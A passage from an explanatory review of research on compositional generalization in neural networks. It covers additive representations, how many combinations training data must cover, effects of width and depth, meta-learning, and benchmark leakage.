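Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network can reproduce any task in the main family to within an error ε using on the order of *m* + 1/√ε neurons. Their construction first adds up the selected modules, which a layer can do with weighted sums. It then multiplies the result by the input, using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

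ReLUs can approximate each square with short straight segments. Halving the length of the segments cuts the error to a quarter, so the number of segments needed to reach error ε grows as 1/√ε.

Each module has 256 weights, apart from biases. Going from 16 to 32 modules therefore doubles what the network has to store, while the number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960. The hidden layers in the construction don't need to get wider, because the modules are stored in the weights and the hidden layers hold only the 256 sums for the current task. The theorem shows that this compact solution exists, but the researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question whether gradient descent is guaranteed to find it.

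When networks generalized well, a linear probe could recover the modules in withheld tasks from their hidden layers. Across networks in the main family, the probe's success explained at least 84% of the variation in generalization. Some networks received a plain list of the modules as input, which a probe can read trivially, but lost this information in deeper layers and failed on new tasks. If a model succeeds on nearly all tasks, some decoder can provably recover the modules. But that decoder takes the task description as input and need not be linear, so only the experiments support the finding about hidden layers.

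A similar correlation appeared in four image generators, tested with prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Across types of prompt, how well a probe could recover the requested parts explained 49–76% of the variation in the generators' success. This is weaker evidence, because a difficult type of prompt could make both the image and the probe worse.

### More images or more combinations

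Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the number of training images from the number of combinations of concept values in them. They trained image classifiers from scratch to recognise two concepts, such as colour and shape, each with *v* values. They varied how many values of the other concept each value was paired with in training, for example how many shapes appeared in red.

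In one test, accuracy was 60–80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones, even with up to four times as many training images of the familiar combinations. But this test paired each value, such as red, with only one other, such as square. If every red object is a square and every square is red, the labels "red" and "square" always occur together, and no number of images can show which label refers to the colour. A test on photographs of real objects is more informative because it paired each value with two of a possible three others. More images of the same combinations still didn't help.

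The clearest comparison used ten digits in ten colours, with 60,000 training images in every case. When training paired each digit with four colours and each colour with four digits, accuracy on new combinations was 66.0%. With eight of each, it was 95.1%. A vision transformer also improved, from 71.0% to 94.5%.

The internal codes also changed with the share of combinations in training. With under 10%, the features were poor even for recognising single concepts. With 25–75%, a probe trained on every combination could read both concepts almost perfectly, but the classifier was right on only 60–80% of new combinations. With more than 75%, each code was close to a sum of one vector per concept, the concepts' directions were nearly at right angles, and accuracy exceeded 90% on most datasets. The additive-code theorem guarantees success with far fewer combinations, but it assumes a fixed encoder.

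Uselis and colleagues also prove that once a code is exactly additive, two partners per value are enough. Suppose training includes red squares, red circles, blue circles, blue triangles, green triangles and green squares. The vector for a red triangle is then

red circle − blue circle + blue triangle

because the vectors for "circle" and "blue" cancel. The proof relies on the training combinations forming a single ring like this one. If red and blue occurred only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, each value would still have two partners, but no chain of subtractions would lead to a red triangle. (The proof also treats its 2*v* equations as independent, although one is redundant. Subtracting the average vector supplies the missing condition.)

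The readout also needs enough dimensions. The proof assumes that the part vectors span 2*v* − 1 dimensions, which is 119 for a dataset with 60 animals and 60 backgrounds. Most vision models are much wider than this, but the required number rises with more concepts and values.

Existing models have only part of this structure. The researchers estimated concept vectors for models such as CLIP and DINOv2 from two partners per value. The best model identified at least one concept in each dataset with over 90% accuracy, but no model was perfect. Very large image collections don't guarantee good coverage. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, many plausible pairs such as "melted apple" occur rarely or never.

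### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies mostly use "data" to mean different things. Redhardt and colleagues scaled the number of distinct tasks, which Uselis and colleagues would call diversity. Neither study found that more examples of the same few combinations are enough. Both also conclude that a chain of shared parts must connect the training combinations. If a colour occurs with only one shape, and that shape occurs only in that colour, the pair is disconnected from the other combinations, and the same kind of disconnection makes the artificial tasks impossible.

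The studies differ on how much coverage a network needs. The image classifiers needed most of the grid, while the task networks needed a smaller share of combinations as the task families grew. One reason may be that the grids were small. Three quarters of a grid of ten digits and ten colours is 75 combinations, while 1% of a family of 100,000 tasks is 1,000. The task networks were also given the modules to combine, whereas the classifiers had to learn from pixels that colour and shape were separate properties. The studies therefore don't settle what share of combinations a language model needs, especially since nobody has a complete list of the parts of language.

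### Width, parameter count and coverage

Greater width should help by reducing interference, because the squared cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages 1/*d*. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argue that this partly explains why larger language models predict text better. They trained a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues and varied the amount of superposition using weight decay, which controls the size of the weights. When the model stored most features along overlapping directions, its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/*d* for a wide range of feature frequencies. When it stored only the most common features, the error depended on how often the missing ones occurred.

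In families of open language models, the squared overlap between the vectors for output words fell roughly as 1/*d*. The part of the prediction error that depends on model size fell at a similar rate, with a fitted exponent of about 0.9 instead of 1. If features have random directions and ten are active, going from 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions would reduce the typical reading error from 0.049 to 0.035. This reduction should help with new combinations as much as with familiar ones.

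However, the prediction error was measured on ordinary text, which consists mostly of familiar combinations. Training can also leave features overlapping even when the network has enough dimensions to separate them, as in the small transformers that Lu and colleagues trained on SCAN. Widening a network can remove overlap caused by too few dimensions, but not overlap caused by combinations missing from the training data, which requires different data.

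Parameter count limits how many facts, words and rules the weights can store. Its effect is hard to separate from that of width in language models, because designers usually increase width and depth together. If depth grows in proportion to width, parameter count grows roughly as the cube of the width, so a model twice as wide has about eight times as many parameters. Redhardt and colleagues varied width and depth, but changing either also changed the parameter count.

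In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Petty and colleagues compared deep, narrow models with shallow, wide ones, keeping the parameter count fixed at each of three sizes from 41 million to 374 million. After fine-tuning, the deeper models generalized better to new combinations, although the benefit of extra layers soon diminished. If a shortage of dimensions had been the main obstacle, the wider models should have done better. Depth may have helped by allowing more operations in sequence, as it does with two-step questions.

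More parameters don't reliably improve performance on every test of composition. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters could infer, for example, that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal. Larger models often did no better. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 78 with 7 billion parameters but only 13 with 14 billion. Probes could still find relevant information in the layers of models of every size, so this drop may have more to do with how the model responds to the prompt than with what it represents.

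### Practice at combining

Training can also teach composition directly. In meta-learning for compositionality, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2023, the meanings of words change from one training episode to the next, so memorizing them doesn't help. An episode might show that "dax" means a green circle, "dax fep" means three green circles and "zup" means a red circle, then ask for "zup fep". The right answer is three red circles. After training on 100,000 such artificial languages, a small transformer handled new instructions about as systematically as people did. It still failed on SCAN's length split, so practice at recombining words didn't extend to longer outputs.

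*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to grids of coloured cells. In one episode, objects of a certain shape might rotate, objects of a certain colour might move right, and objects with a certain neighbour might grow to the left. The model sees six examples with one of these cues and six with two, then must predict what happens to an object with all three. The test used combinations of transformations that hadn't appeared in training. In a control condition, models saw three examples of the full combination, so they didn't have to recombine anything.

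| Model | Given the full combination | Given only its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 5.7 million parameters | 99.9% | 78.3% |
| Specialist model for grid puzzles, 8 billion parameters | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same specialist after training on the test puzzles' examples | not tested | 78.2% |
| o3-mini at low effort (January 2025) | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 30.1% | 2.7% |
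| GPT-4o (2024) | 22.3% | 1.0% |

The small transformer was trained on nearly 83,000 episodes of the same kind, while the general models had only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't measure which is better at composition in general. The specialist is more informative because it had already trained on many grid puzzles. It could copy a combination it was shown, but it could build one from parts only after extra training on the examples in the test puzzles. Suitable training therefore mattered far more here than having over a thousand times as many parameters.

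The small transformer also depended on seeing intermediate steps. Its accuracy averaged 87% over four ways of dividing the data. The average fell to 75% without the single-cue examples and to 21% without the two-cue examples, with large differences between runs in the latter case. The model generalized to triples much more easily from pairs than from single transformations.

Without such practice, small models can fail completely. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of transformer, each with about a million parameters, to apply named sequences of operations to objects on a grid. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 81% on sequences from training, but from 0% to 0.1% on new pairs of the same operations. The models often carried out an operation from training instead of the one requested. Larger models did little better on the new pairs, and neither more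 training examples nor longer training improved accuracy, which fits the finding that more examples of the same combinations don't help.

The researchers also gave larger models five examples in a prompt. When the operations were named in plain words, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, solved 19 of 50 problems that used a combination shown in the examples and 4 of 50 that used a new one. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, solved 39 and 14. The newer model did better on both kinds of problem but still solved far fewer with new combinations.

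### What a benchmark score can show

Scores on harder grid puzzles have since risen sharply. ARC-AGI-2 gives a model a few examples of an unstated rule and asks it to apply the rule to a new grid, and many of its puzzles combine several rules. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in "ARC-AGI-2" that o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Failures of models from 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

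The rise shows that models can now solve puzzles that need several rules at once, but it doesn't show how. A puzzle can be new while its combination of rules is familiar, because a developer may have trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. Models also write out long chains of reasoning, which lets them apply one rule at a time instead of representing the whole combination at once. Size, training data, training methods and the amount of reasoning may all have changed between o3 and Astra, so we can't separate their effects by comparing the two scores.

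A benchmark may separate its training and test examples, but a language model's earlier training data may have included the test combinations. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this "combination leakage" in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. SCAN and COGS are especially vulnerable because they use simple English and have been public for years.

Their alternative is to show a model every example and ask it for a program that generates them all. In their task, there are 16 four-letter strings, and each letter in a string controls four cells of a grid. They measure a program by the size of the lookup table it needs. Storing every string separately takes a table of size 320, while storing the effect of each letter takes only 40. When each letter controlled one row, o3-mini's programs averaged 47. When each letter controlled four randomly placed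 cells, they averaged 318, with almost no errors. The model had memorized the examples because it didn't find the parts, and scoring only the correctness of its outputs would have missed this. This method doesn't need unseen combinations, but it measures whether a model can describe a rule, not whether its internal representations would extend to a new case.

Researchers can answer that question with controlled training, because they know exactly which combinations the network has seen. They can keep the number of images fixed and change only the combinations, as in the experiment with coloured digits, or keep the number of parameters fixed and change only the depth. But these networks are small and their data artificial, so effects may differ in models that learn from most of the public internet. A more relevant test for large models would train several from scratch on the same natural text,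 with chosen word pairs removed from some copies of the text, and vary width separately from parameter count. Comparing the models on the removed pairs would show how much the missing combinations reduce performance at each width.
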